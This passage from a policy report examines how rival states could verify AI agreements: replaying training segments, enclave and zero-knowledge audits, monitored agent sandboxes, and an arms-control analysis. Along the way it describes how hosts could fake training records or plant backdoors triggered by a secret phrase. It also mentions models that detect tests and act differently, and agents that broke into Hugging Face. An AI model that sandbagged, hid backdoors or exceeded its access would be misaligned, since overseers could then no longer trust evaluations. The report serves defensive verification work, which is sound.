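The United States and the Soviet Union tested each other's monitoring equipment in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. The Americans preferred to time how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried close to the bomb, while the Soviets preferred seismic measurements from a distance.

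The two governments invited each other's scientists to one explosion each. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side's technicians brought their own instruments to the other's test site and worked out with their hosts what the equipment could record. The two countries signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

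The experiment gave both sides practice in admitting a rival's instruments to a secret site while protecting what the instruments weren't supposed to measure. It didn't settle the scientific dispute by itself, and warmer relations had much to do with the result. It is still a good precedent for AI because it required only permission for one event at a time, not a finished agreement.

An AI version could use a small cluster and a model with no commercial or military value. Each side would install its equipment and then try to cheat. The host would run undeclared work, and the inspectors would try to extract the model. At the price above, 128 H100s would cost about $4 million, and engineers and secure premises would add substantially to that. The main difference from 1988 is that the Americans and Soviets already had working instruments, while those for AI inspection still need to be developed.

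Engineers have so far demonstrated only some of the pieces on AI hardware. Nvidia sells attestation, researchers have shown they can locate H100s by measuring signal delay, and Fleet Intelligence runs on many chips. In all of these cases, the owners cooperated. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of on-chip controls, and the open guarantee processor and the tamper-proof enclosure are still proposals. Petrie and colleagues suggest sampling modules and taking them apart only at a later stage, once governments have decided to cooperate.

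ARIA's support for flexHEG is one example of public funding. Petrie and colleagues want governments to pay for an open guarantee processor and for seals and cameras suited to chips already in data centers. They also want funding for ways to prove how many operations went into a model, starting with the attestation features that chips already have. They would have governments require tamper protection in their security standards and in orders for their own high-security data centers, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it before any treaty exists. They point out that even a few prototype modules would let the two sides practice, for example by testing a model together in a way that both could verify.

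## Re-running samples of the declared work

Power meters and chip sensors might show inspectors that a data center trained a model, but not whether the host described the training truthfully. One way to check is to repeat small parts of the work and compare the results. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include this method.

### The procedure

The host divides a training run into segments of a fixed number of steps. The check then works as follows:

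1. During the run, the host saves its code and settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and the state of the model at the end of each segment.
2. As the run proceeds, the host sends the inspecting side a commitment (a hash) to each of these items.
3. Once the commitments have arrived, the inspectors pick segments at random.
4. The host loads the files for those segments into a guarded cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the commitments.
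5. The cluster repeats the training in each chosen segment and compares its result with the state that the host recorded. The segment passes if the difference is within an agreed tolerance.

If the host knew in advance which segments the inspectors would choose, it could run those honestly and invent the rest. The procedure also works for inference, where the host records requests, answers and settings, and the cluster checks a sample of the answers.

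Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed most of this procedure as a way for governments to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, and small numerical differences would build up.

### Faking the record

Shavit adapted the idea from Jia and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which aimed to settle disputes over who owns a model. Someone who trained a model has the states saved during training, while a thief has only the final weights. A verifier can therefore ask for the saved states and re-run the training between some of them.

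*Proof-of-Learning* counts a fake training record as dishonest only if producing it takes less computation than the original training. That standard suits a thief trying to save money, but a government hiding a forbidden run might spend twice what the original training cost to make a convincing false record, and it would have the true record to work from.

Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original check. A cheater could choose "random" starting weights that were already close to the finished model, so that a short fake run would reach it. They could also invent or reorder training data so that each step moved the weights the way they wanted.

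Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made both tricks much harder by no longer letting the host choose the starting weights or the order of the data. The host hashes its dataset, and that hash, combined with a short random number, determines both. Changing a single character in the data changes both completely, so the host has no known efficient way to work backward from a finished model to a false dataset.

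They also found a test that doesn't require any retraining. For a short time, a model fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, which the researchers measured as:

memorization of an example = average error on unseen examples − error on that example

In an honest record, the model's memorization of a training example peaks in the state saved just after it trained on that example. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and on models with up to a billion. In one simulated fraud, the host trained honestly at first, then filled in the rest of the record by blending two saved states. The model's error still fell smoothly, but the peaks disappeared. The new tests required about 1.3 percent of the original training compute when they used 1 percent of the data. Inspectors would still have to re-run any suspicious segments.

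Re-running a segment can reveal undeclared data, which the memorization test can't detect because inspectors have no copy of that data to test. In the experiments, re-running exposed a segment in which the host had secretly mixed 5 percent computer code into ordinary web text. But inspectors could still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which might be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input).

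Reinforcement learning poses a bigger problem. The model generates much of the data during training, so the host can't commit to it in advance. The host could commit to each batch of answers as the model produced it, and inspectors could replay a sample, but the host would then have more freedom to craft batches that led to the result it wanted. Since so much recent training uses reinforcement learning, researchers need to solve this before inspectors can rely on the method for leading models.

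### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a host declares a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, divided into one million equal segments, but in 1 percent of them it trained something else and invented the record. By the sampling formula used for the chip register, a random sample of 300 segments has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false one. Re-running the sample would take 0.03 percent of the original compute, or about three and a half days on a guarded cluster of 256 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed.

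If only 0.01 percent of the segments are false, the same 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors would need about 30,000 checks to bring the chance back to 95 percent. Those checks would use 3 percent of the original compute and take the same cluster 11 months. If the host falsified only ten segments, inspectors would have to re-run about a quarter of all segments for the same 95 percent chance.

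Random re-running can therefore confirm that most of a run is real, but it is likely to miss small alterations. In this example, 1 percent of the run is 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft treaty's limit for a whole training run. Falsifying a hundred segments would free only 10²² FLOP, which is far too little to train a leading model from scratch but possibly enough to give an existing model a forbidden ability.

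The host would also need to store a million saved states. Shavit expected each might take up terabytes. Even at one terabyte each, they would total an exabyte, and the hard drives to hold them would cost about €18 million at the prices Cankaya and colleagues used. The host could keep fewer states and recreate the others on request. But a recreated state matches its commitment only if every bit is the same, which ordinary training software doesn't guarantee.

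### Why honest results differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds the small numbers to 1.00 one at a time, it rounds each result back to 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add those parts can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together. Two runs of the same job can therefore give slightly different results even when the operator is honest. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so the differences grow.

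To allow for this, Choi and colleagues describe a test that compares the mismatch with how far the model moved during the segment:

error = distance between the two end states ÷ average distance that the weights moved

If the weights moved 100 units during training and the two runs end 2 units apart, the error is 2 percent. The limit on this error must be loose enough for honest hosts to pass, but a looser limit gives a dishonest host more room to alter the weights. *OVIG* (2026), a proposed method for checking outsourced training, instead compares the gradients (the adjustments computed during training). It allows for the differences that honest runs show on different hardware, so inspectors wouldn't need exactly the same chips as the host. But a tolerance that covers more kinds of chip may also let a dishonest host hide more cheating.

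### Checking answers to users

A tiny rounding difference between two runs of a model can change a close choice between two tokens, and the two answers may then have little in common. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, avoids this by feeding the recorded answer back through the declared model. The inspecting side compares each recorded token with what the model predicts from the recorded tokens before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

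The host has to declare the model, the number format, the settings for choosing tokens and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices). A statistical test then checks whether any remaining differences between the original and re-run outputs look like rounding errors or a departure from the declaration, such as a different model.

The estimate of 0.1 hidden bits per token for the Secure Gateway Device comes from a 2025 test by Rinberg and others, which Cankaya and colleagues cite. The test used a model with 30 billion weights and allowed one false alarm in 10,000. A free choice among about 152,000 tokens can carry 17 bits, and the remaining discrepancies could carry less than 0.5 percent of that.

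Eliminating the rounding differences would be better. Cankaya and colleagues report that many inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests are the same. In 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for its own model that gives the same result regardless of how many requests it handles together. The host would have to log its software versions, how it grouped requests and how it divided the work among chips. Inspectors could then demand an exact match, provided they had the same type of chip or a program that reproduced its rounding.

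### A working system for cloud customers

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a working version for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) without seeing its weights. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the work by both layer and training step; one block might cover four layers of the model for eight steps. The company records and hashes only the values at the edges of each block. The customer later picks blocks to be recomputed in a secure enclave, a protected area of an ordinary processor, which never has to hold the whole model.

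They measured these costs for 2,048 training examples on two language models, with 14 billion and 8 billion weights:

| | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | 11–28% | 18–36% |
| Stored records | 179–304 GB | 131–201 GB |
| Time for the enclave to recompute one block | 30–122 seconds | 21–76 seconds |

Larger blocks reduce the extra training time and storage but take longer to check. Even at the lowest storage rate for Qwen, a million examples would produce about 87 terabytes of records. The enclave took 78 seconds to recompute one Qwen block of four layers and eight steps, while the entire training job took 135 seconds. Inspectors checking a leading model would need AI chips in a guarded cluster, not just ordinary processors.

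Detection depended heavily on the type of fraud. The researchers calculated that, for the Llama model, checking 5 percent of the blocks would catch a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps 87 percent of the time. If the company altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, the change could fit in one block, so checking half the blocks would catch it only half the time.

The study also showed that a cheat could exploit the tolerance when a model uses 16-bit numbers, by making small changes to its intermediate calculations that alter its answer but stay within the normal rounding error. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which exposed the changes. But according to the figures in Kimpson and colleagues, an A100's peak speed for standard 32-bit arithmetic is one-sixteenth of its peak for 16-bit, so few developers would agree to switch.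 Exactly reproducible 16-bit software looks more practical.

Jin and colleagues point out that a company would rarely have time to work out such changes while a customer waits for an answer. A host that wrote the requests itself would not face that time limit. The tolerance was less of a problem for training, because planting a backdoor required changes far larger than the 16-bit rounding error.

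AFTUNE assumes that nobody can break into the enclave, an assumption that would be risky when a government owns the building. It also assumes that the customer supplies the training data and settings. Under a treaty, the host would choose both, so inspectors could confirm that the host used the data it declared but would need separate tests to tell whether that data was allowed.

Jin and colleagues prefer to start checking only after training has finished, because a dishonest company could learn from the pattern of earlier checks. Under a treaty, inspectors would then discover a violation only after the forbidden model existed. They could instead check during the run, choosing uniformly at random from the segments already committed. The host would then learn how often they check but not which segments they will pick next.

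### Inside the guarded cluster

In Shavit's plan, the inspecting side receives only hashes before the check. The host then supplies the code, data and model states inside the guarded cluster, where the checking programs process them in readable form but the inspectors never see them that way. Both governments would have to review those programs beforehand, because the inspecting side could write one to copy the data and the host could write one to report a match every time.

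Only a short report in a fixed format should leave the cluster. For each segment, it would state whether the files matched their commitments and whether the re-run was within the tolerance. The cluster could also test the model against the treaty's rules and report, for example, whether the model scored below an agreed limit. Drives and other storage should stay inside until both sides have watched them being destroyed.

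Secure enclaves can't yet replace the guards, because re-running a segment of a large model takes several chips at once, and the protected mode on AI chips did not support multi-chip jobs when Ansari reviewed it. According to Baker and colleagues, building small clusters that both sides can physically secure is still an open challenge.

The guarded cluster might also need hardware that only the host has, such as a chip it designed itself. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the host's type of chip without trusting it, and using network taps to control everything that enters or leaves. Choi and colleagues suggest instead that the host repeat the segment on its own machines, saving states at shorter intervals. The inspectors would pick one of the shorter pieces, and the two sides would repeat the process until the piece was small enough for the inspectors to check.

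### Work that nobody declared

Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work happened. A host could train a lawful model, declare it truthfully and pass every check, then train a forbidden one in spare time on the same chips. Shavit suggests that companies voluntarily publish hashed records of their training runs, but acknowledges that these records would not prove that the companies hadn't also trained other models in secret.

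To rule out undeclared work, inspectors would have to account for all of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The host logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the two sides calculate whether enough time is left for a violation.

For example, 10,000 H100s provide 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. If the confirmed work needed 700,000, the remaining 200,000 chip-days could supply about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed. That would be too little for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips during that period, but enough for one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

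The calculation depends on how long the confirmed work took. Suppose the host claims that its declared training ran at 30 percent of peak speed when it actually ran at 45 percent. A third of the 700,000 chip-days would then be free, enough for another 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could time the segments they re-run, but a small cluster doesn't have all the network delays and breakdowns of a large one. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best achievable speed as an open problem. A power meter could add some evidence, but a lot of work could still go undetected.

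Shavit's original design used the chips' memory to find undeclared training. Firmware would interrupt each chip at random, about once every ten days in the worked example, and record a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The host would then have to produce a training record that led to exactly those weights. For a world with 10 million AI chips, Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run well above 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. With Epoch AI's more recent count of 20.2 million frontier chips, both numbers would roughly double.

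This plan depends on firmware that the host can't secretly change. Many AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, which has no training record to compare with the snapshot. Shavit would exempt some chips until inspectors could reliably identify such work, and a cheat would try to use the exempt ones.

Inspectors could get a third kind of evidence by tapping the cables between chips and looking for traffic that the declared jobs don't explain. According to Baker and colleagues, the unsolved problem is how to show from this traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed workload. The taps would reveal little about a job that fits on a single chip, but a large training run has to move data between many chips.

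## Auditing a model without seeing it

Re-running samples of a training run can confirm how a state made a model, but not what the finished model can do. If an agreement forbids models that help people build biological weapons, for example, someone has to test the model. Testing usually requires one side to reveal a secret to the other, either the developer's model weights or the tester's questions.

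Developers have good reason not to hand over a model's weights, since anyone with a copy has the model. Testers also have good reason to keep their questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to give safe answers. Questions about pathogens or cyberattacks may also show how much a government knows about these subjects. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both the developer and the tester, a condition it calls mutual privacy.

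For now, testers mostly depend on contracts and goodwill. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A rival government would probably not accept those terms.

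### Testing inside an enclave

Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read what is inside a secure enclave, so it can hold both sides' secrets at once. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test that works this way and built a prototype:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test. Its source code is public, so each side can calculate its fingerprint.
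2. The enclave starts the program and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the enclave can decrypt it. The processor then signs an attestation containing the program's fingerprint and the public key.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The host then encrypts its model, the inspecting side encrypts its questions and scoring code, and both send them in.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in an isolated compartment, so that neither the model nor the scoring code can interfere with the main program.
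5. The enclave releases a single result, with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring code.

Inspectors might learn that a particular model answered 31 of 500 dangerous questions, without seeing its weights or its answers. A score out of 500 can carry only about nine bits, while a terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion. Scoring code written to steal the model could therefore leak almost none of it, though it could report one well-chosen fact in place of the score. The host would want to review the code to prevent this, but might then learn something about the test.

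The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight so that it would fit. It ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and produced 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, but most of the roughly 48-fold difference between the prototype and the graphics chip came from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on AI chips with built-in enclaves might cost as little as five times the normal amount.

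Even in the slow version, a test of a million tokens would cost only $58, but it would take more than six days. Compression is a bigger concern, because a compressed model might stay under a danger limit that the original exceeds. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51 percent and the uncompressed one 59 percent, partly because of the lost precision. The enclave can do the compression itself and sign a record of it, which would stop the host from substituting a weaker model but would not restore the lost ability.

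### Trials with real secrets

The first trial between a leading developer and a government institute took place in 2024. The nonprofit OpenMined describes it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test a model in an Nvidia H100 enclave. They used OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets organizations run approved code on data they don't share. Anthropic supplied an openly available model as a stand-in for its own.

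According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, GPT-2 stood in for the proprietary model and the questions came from a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for independent audits of leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues noted that PySyft had been tried only on small systems that were not in commercial use. They said the method would have to become much more efficient before it could work for frontier models.

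A second trial in 2026 protected real secrets. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished safety prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts, written to draw out content harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

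This is much better evidence than the GPT-2 trial, although everyone involved wanted it to succeed. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report, explains that an enclave does not keep both sides' secrets by default, so the partners had to build that protection on top of its more basic guarantees. According to the report, the H100 enclave was in Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to protect their prompts from the company that ran the machines. Treaty inspectors could be in the same position with a host that has a much stronger motive to break in.

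NIST, the US government's standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software in research on AI evaluation that will inform voluntary standards.

### Monitoring an agent

A model's score on a set of questions reveals little about how it behaves as an agent, using tools such as email or a command line. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a system for checking this inside enclaves. They call it a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment where regulators can monitor an AI system before its release. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one such sandbox.

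In KNOX, one model turns the user's request into a plan. The system then lists the tool calls and operating-system functions the plan needs, along with any privacy laws that apply. A second model carries out the plan, and a monitor blocks any action not on the list. A log records every action and decision, with each entry linked to the one before by a hash, so deleting or reordering entries would be obvious. The hardware signs a summary of the log, and several regulators can check it independently.

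Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with models of 8 to 14 billion weights, on Intel processors and an H100. In 400 scenarios with simulated versions of 40 services, such as Gmail and Slack, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. This was expected because the monitor accepts only exact matches, which means it would also block harmless changes of plan. In 100 cases involving forbidden operating-system functions, the monitor alone stopped 74 percent, and adding restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest.

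The privacy rules were harder to enforce because another AI model had to judge whether each disclosure was lawful. It blocked all unlawful disclosures by two of the models but only 82 percent of those by the third. It also blocked 4 to 10 percent of lawful disclosures.

Together, the checks added at most 0.42 percent to the running time, on top of the overhead of using an enclave, which earlier benchmarks put below 7 percent. The experiment did not test the monitoring against a hostile state. The attacker in the scenarios was an outsider who planted malicious instructions in material the agent read, and Duddu and colleagues excluded attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine. Their signed evidence also does not directly show that the machine installed the restrictions on operating-system functions, a gap they leave for later work.

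### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The host can produce one on its own machines, because a false statement would almost certainly fail the check whatever hardware the host used. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply this to statements of the form:

score = agreed measure of (model with committed weights, run on the auditor's text)

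The inspecting side first chooses the measure and the range of acceptable scores. The host, whose model architecture is public, then sends a commitment to its weights. The inspecting side reveals its chosen text only after receiving the commitment, so the host can't substitute a model trained to do well on that text. The host runs the model and reports the score, with a proof that each layer of the calculation follows from the committed weights and the text. The inspecting side can check the proof without seeing the weights.

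Checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the host claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way would take 64 billion individual multiplications. A checker could instead pick a random list of 4,000 numbers, r, and test whether:

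A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 48 million multiplications, and the two sides will almost certainly differ if C is wrong. Liang and colleagues use sumcheck, a more elaborate method that also relies on random challenges. It reduces a claim about a whole table to a claim about a single value, which the host can prove from its commitment without revealing the table. For functions such as exponentials, the proof uses public tables of precomputed values.

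Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves only the model's final score, not how the host trained it, although its name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training". The time needed for the proof therefore does not depend on the length of the training run. Proving the training itself would take far longer. An earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

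### From 13 billion weights to a trillion

On one Nvidia A100, zkLLMPoT took 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. These figures include only the operations the prototype covers. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, filling some gaps with estimates from fitted curves. They did not prove a real model's score from start to finish. Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the host would have to do this only once per model.

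Leading models may have a trillion weights or more, and the time a proof would take at that size is uncertain. Across the models in the study, the number of weights rose 104-fold while proving time rose only 8.3-fold. If that trend continued, a proof for a trillion weights would take about 16 minutes. If proving time instead rose in proportion to the number of weights once models passed 13 billion, it would take 2.8 hours.

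Both figures are open to doubt. In the smaller models, more than half of the time went to softmax, a step whose duration depends mainly on the length of the text and the model's internal layout. The multiplications that involve the weights took only 4 to 6 seconds, but that time rises more directly with model size and would probably make up most of the total in a very large model. A trillion weights would also not fit in the memory of a single A100, and dividing the proof among many chips would add delays that the study did not measure. Commitment time rose almost in proportion to the number of weights, and at the measured rate one chip would need a day and a half to commit to a trillion.

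The length of the test may be the greater obstacle. The benchmarks used 512 tokens, or about 400 words. The work for softmax grows with the square of the length, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as much. For the smaller models, this step would go from about 30 seconds to 50 minutes. Proving a 13-billion-weight model's answers to 1,000 short questions, one at a time, would take about 36 hours, which is manageable. But testing whether an agent can break into a network could take hundreds of thousands of tokens, and would involve other computers that the proof doesn't cover.

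In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci judged that zero-knowledge proofs were still prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of weights. The zkLLMPoT results make short tests of such models look more feasible, but they don't yet show that anyone can prove a leading model's score.

The host also sees the text in this method, so the inspecting side would need fresh questions for every test and could not use questions containing weapons secrets.

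### Splitting the secrets

Secure multi-party computation can hide both the model and the questions without relying on a trusted chip. Each side splits its numbers into random shares. For example, if the arithmetic wraps around at 100, the host could split a weight of 7 into 52 and 55, because their sum, 107, wraps around to 7. It would keep one share and send the other to the inspecting side, which could not work out the weight from that share alone.

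Each side's computer can add shares on its own, but the computers have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers. A large model does billions of multiplications per token. Software can handle many of them in one exchange, but the model's layers still have to run in order, and functions such as exponentials usually need several exchanges. If a model has 80 layers, each needing ten exchanges, and an exchange between continents takes 0.2 seconds, the delays alone would come to 160 seconds per token. Putting both computers in one building would greatly reduce the delays, but whoever controlled the building might be able to seize both sides' shares.

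Bicakci considers this method too demanding for large models in the near term, because communication grows so much with model size. A related method, homomorphic encryption, would let the host run its model on encrypted questions without decrypting them. Bicakci calls it impractical by several orders of magnitude for models of this type. With either method, the inspecting side would also need separate evidence that the host had supplied its real model.

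### How the methods compare

The table includes the guarded cluster used for re-running training, because it could also run secret tests.

| Method | What stays hidden | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test in an enclave | Weights and questions | A particular model got a particular score | The chipmaker, and anyone with physical access | About 48 times a graphics chip in the prototype; perhaps 5 times on AI chips | Pilots between cooperating parties, one with a commercial model |
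| Monitored agent (KNOX) | Weights, but not the agent's logged actions | What the agent did and what the monitor blocked | As above, plus an AI judge for privacy rules | Under 1% on top of the enclave | Research prototype with models of 8–14 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLMPoT) | Weights, but not the architecture or the questions | A committed model got a score on a given text | Only the cryptography and the checking software | 41–131 seconds per 512 tokens for models of 1.1–13 billion weights, covered operations only | Benchmarks of separate operations |
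| Multi-party computation | Weights and questions | The result of a joint calculation, if both sides follow the rules | No chipmaker, but the host must supply the real model | Very high for large models | Research |
| Guarded cluster | Weights and questions | The result of programs that both sides have reviewed | Guards and reviewers from both sides | Chips, premises and guards | Proposal |

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to any of these audits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and roughly estimate their cost. A basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels, which would need continuous access and specialized verification technology, might cost several million dollars a year.

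Only audits at the highest level would remain reliable if a well-funded opponent tried hard to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues say such audits may be necessary to verify cooperation between the United States and China, but are not feasible today.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A host could have a safe model audited and then give its users, or its army, a different one. Schnabl and colleagues propose to prevent this by also running the public service in enclaves. Each enclave would load a model only if its fingerprint matched the audited model's, and each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to that model and its test score. But the host would need enclaves on every server. On servers without them, inspectors could check a random sample of logged answers by re-running them on the audited model.

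Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a routine update would break the link to the test. The parties would have to decide which updates need a new test. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically after an important change, but they note that nobody has agreed on how large that change must be. The host could also leave the weights alone and change the model's standing instructions or remove a filter that blocks dangerous answers, so the fingerprint would have to cover those parts too.

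The tested version may also differ slightly from the one in use for technical reasons. The proofs in zkLLMPoT apply to a copy of the model with rounded weights, and the enclave prototype used a compressed copy. If the score is close to the limit, inspectors would need to know how much the rounding or compression affects it.

None of these methods can test a model that the host never declared. Inspectors would have to rely on compute accounting and informants to find one.

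### When a good score misleads

A model can also pass the test and still be dangerous. A host might train it to fail on any question about pathogens unless the question includes a secret phrase. If the host commits to the weights before it sees the questions, it can't prepare for those exact questions, but it can easily guess the subject. Some models also detect tests and may behave differently during them.

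Testers therefore often want more than the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors may need to see the model's internal calculations, train it further, or test a version without its safety restrictions. A model that fails a test as delivered may pass after a few days of training on the right examples, and a state could easily do that training after the inspectors left.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much it helps an auditor to see a model's internal calculations. In one experiment, a simulated developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's response to a different input instead of the real one. Internal access was decisive for detecting these swaps, and mattered more than asking more questions or using a larger detection program. But the experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, which are much simpler than a language model.

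In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the internal layer nearest the output was crucial, but access to deeper layers was not. More access did not always improve results on types of lies that the detector had not been trained on. Inspectors should therefore not assume that full access would let them recognize a type of deception they had never seen.

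An enclave can let the scoring code read the model's internal calculations, or train the model further on secret examples, without showing the weights to anyone. The code would still release only a score. The host would have to review this more intrusive code carefully, and further training would take much more computing power than asking the model questions.

### An enclave in the host's building

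Researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server extracts secrets from its enclaves. A state that owned the data center could work on its machines for months in private. If it extracted a signing key, it could sign results for tests that never took place. If it could read the enclave's memory, it could copy the secret test questions and train its next model to answer them safely.

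Moving the enclave to the inspecting side's building would put the host's weights at risk instead. In either building, the attestation is only as trustworthy as the chipmaker that vouches for its keys, and each government would distrust the other's chipmakers.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several types of enclave, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. They point out that this makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe, since breaking one enclave is enough to expose them. Suppose a test runs on one American and one Chinese enclave, inspectors accept the result only if both agree, and an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking each. The attacker would have a 1 percent chance of breaking both, which would make it possible to forge the result, but a 19 percent chance of breaking at least one, which would be enough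 to steal the secrets.

Rivals running secret tests would be safer putting the enclave inside a guarded cluster. The guards would provide most of the security, and the enclave would be a second barrier if a guard were careless or corrupt. Once zero-knowledge proofs work for models as large as the host's, the host could use them instead for tests whose questions don't need to stay secret. It could produce the proofs in its own building, without foreign guards or chips.

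## What the inspected state still gives away

Even after a perfectly private audit, a rival would know that a model exists, roughly when its developer finished it and how it scored. Site visits, meters and chip counts would give away much more. Anything inspectors learn beyond what they came to check is collateral information, and a government has to weigh the harm it could do against the benefit of checking on its rival.

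### How much inspection both sides could accept

Let x be the share of a data center's work that inspectors can check, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). A workable agreement needs a value of x that meets two conditions:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

harm from exposure < value of the agreement

More inspection makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals more about the inspected state, so the need to deter cheating sets a minimum level of inspection and the harm from exposure sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two governments can't agree, even if both would rather accept limits than race.

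The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if caught cheating, gain 60 by cheating, and gain 40 from the agreement. If inspectors check a share x of its work, the chance of detection is x and the harm from exposing information is 80x. Inspectors would have to check more than 60 percent of the work to deter cheating, but the state would accept checks on less than 50 percent. The table shows how a privacy method could change this.

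| Case | Inspectors must check more than | The host accepts less than | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy method | 60% | 50% | None |
| Method halves exposure | 60% | 100% | 60–100% |
| Method halves exposure and cuts detection by a quarter | 80% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Method halves exposure and detection | 120% (impossible) | 100% | None |

A method that weakens detection as much as it reduces exposure therefore achieves nothing. In this example, exposure per unit of detection has to fall by more than a sixth before any agreement is possible. Real methods can fail this test. For example, slowing a site's power meter to one reading a second would reveal less to a rival, but in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues it also left most training undetected.

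The parties could instead change what a state loses or gains by cheating. If a state lost 130 units when caught, inspectors would need to check only 46 percent of the work, and there would be a narrow range of workable inspection rates even without any privacy method. A looser rule could also help, because a state gains less from exceeding a high training cap than from breaking a near-total ban.

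### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of this dilemma. One state may secretly arm, and the other may respond with an attack or an arms race. Each attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and monitors detect an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ (tau). The model assumes that everyone notices a successful attempt immediately, so:

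chance that cheating comes to light = λ + τ × (1 − λ)

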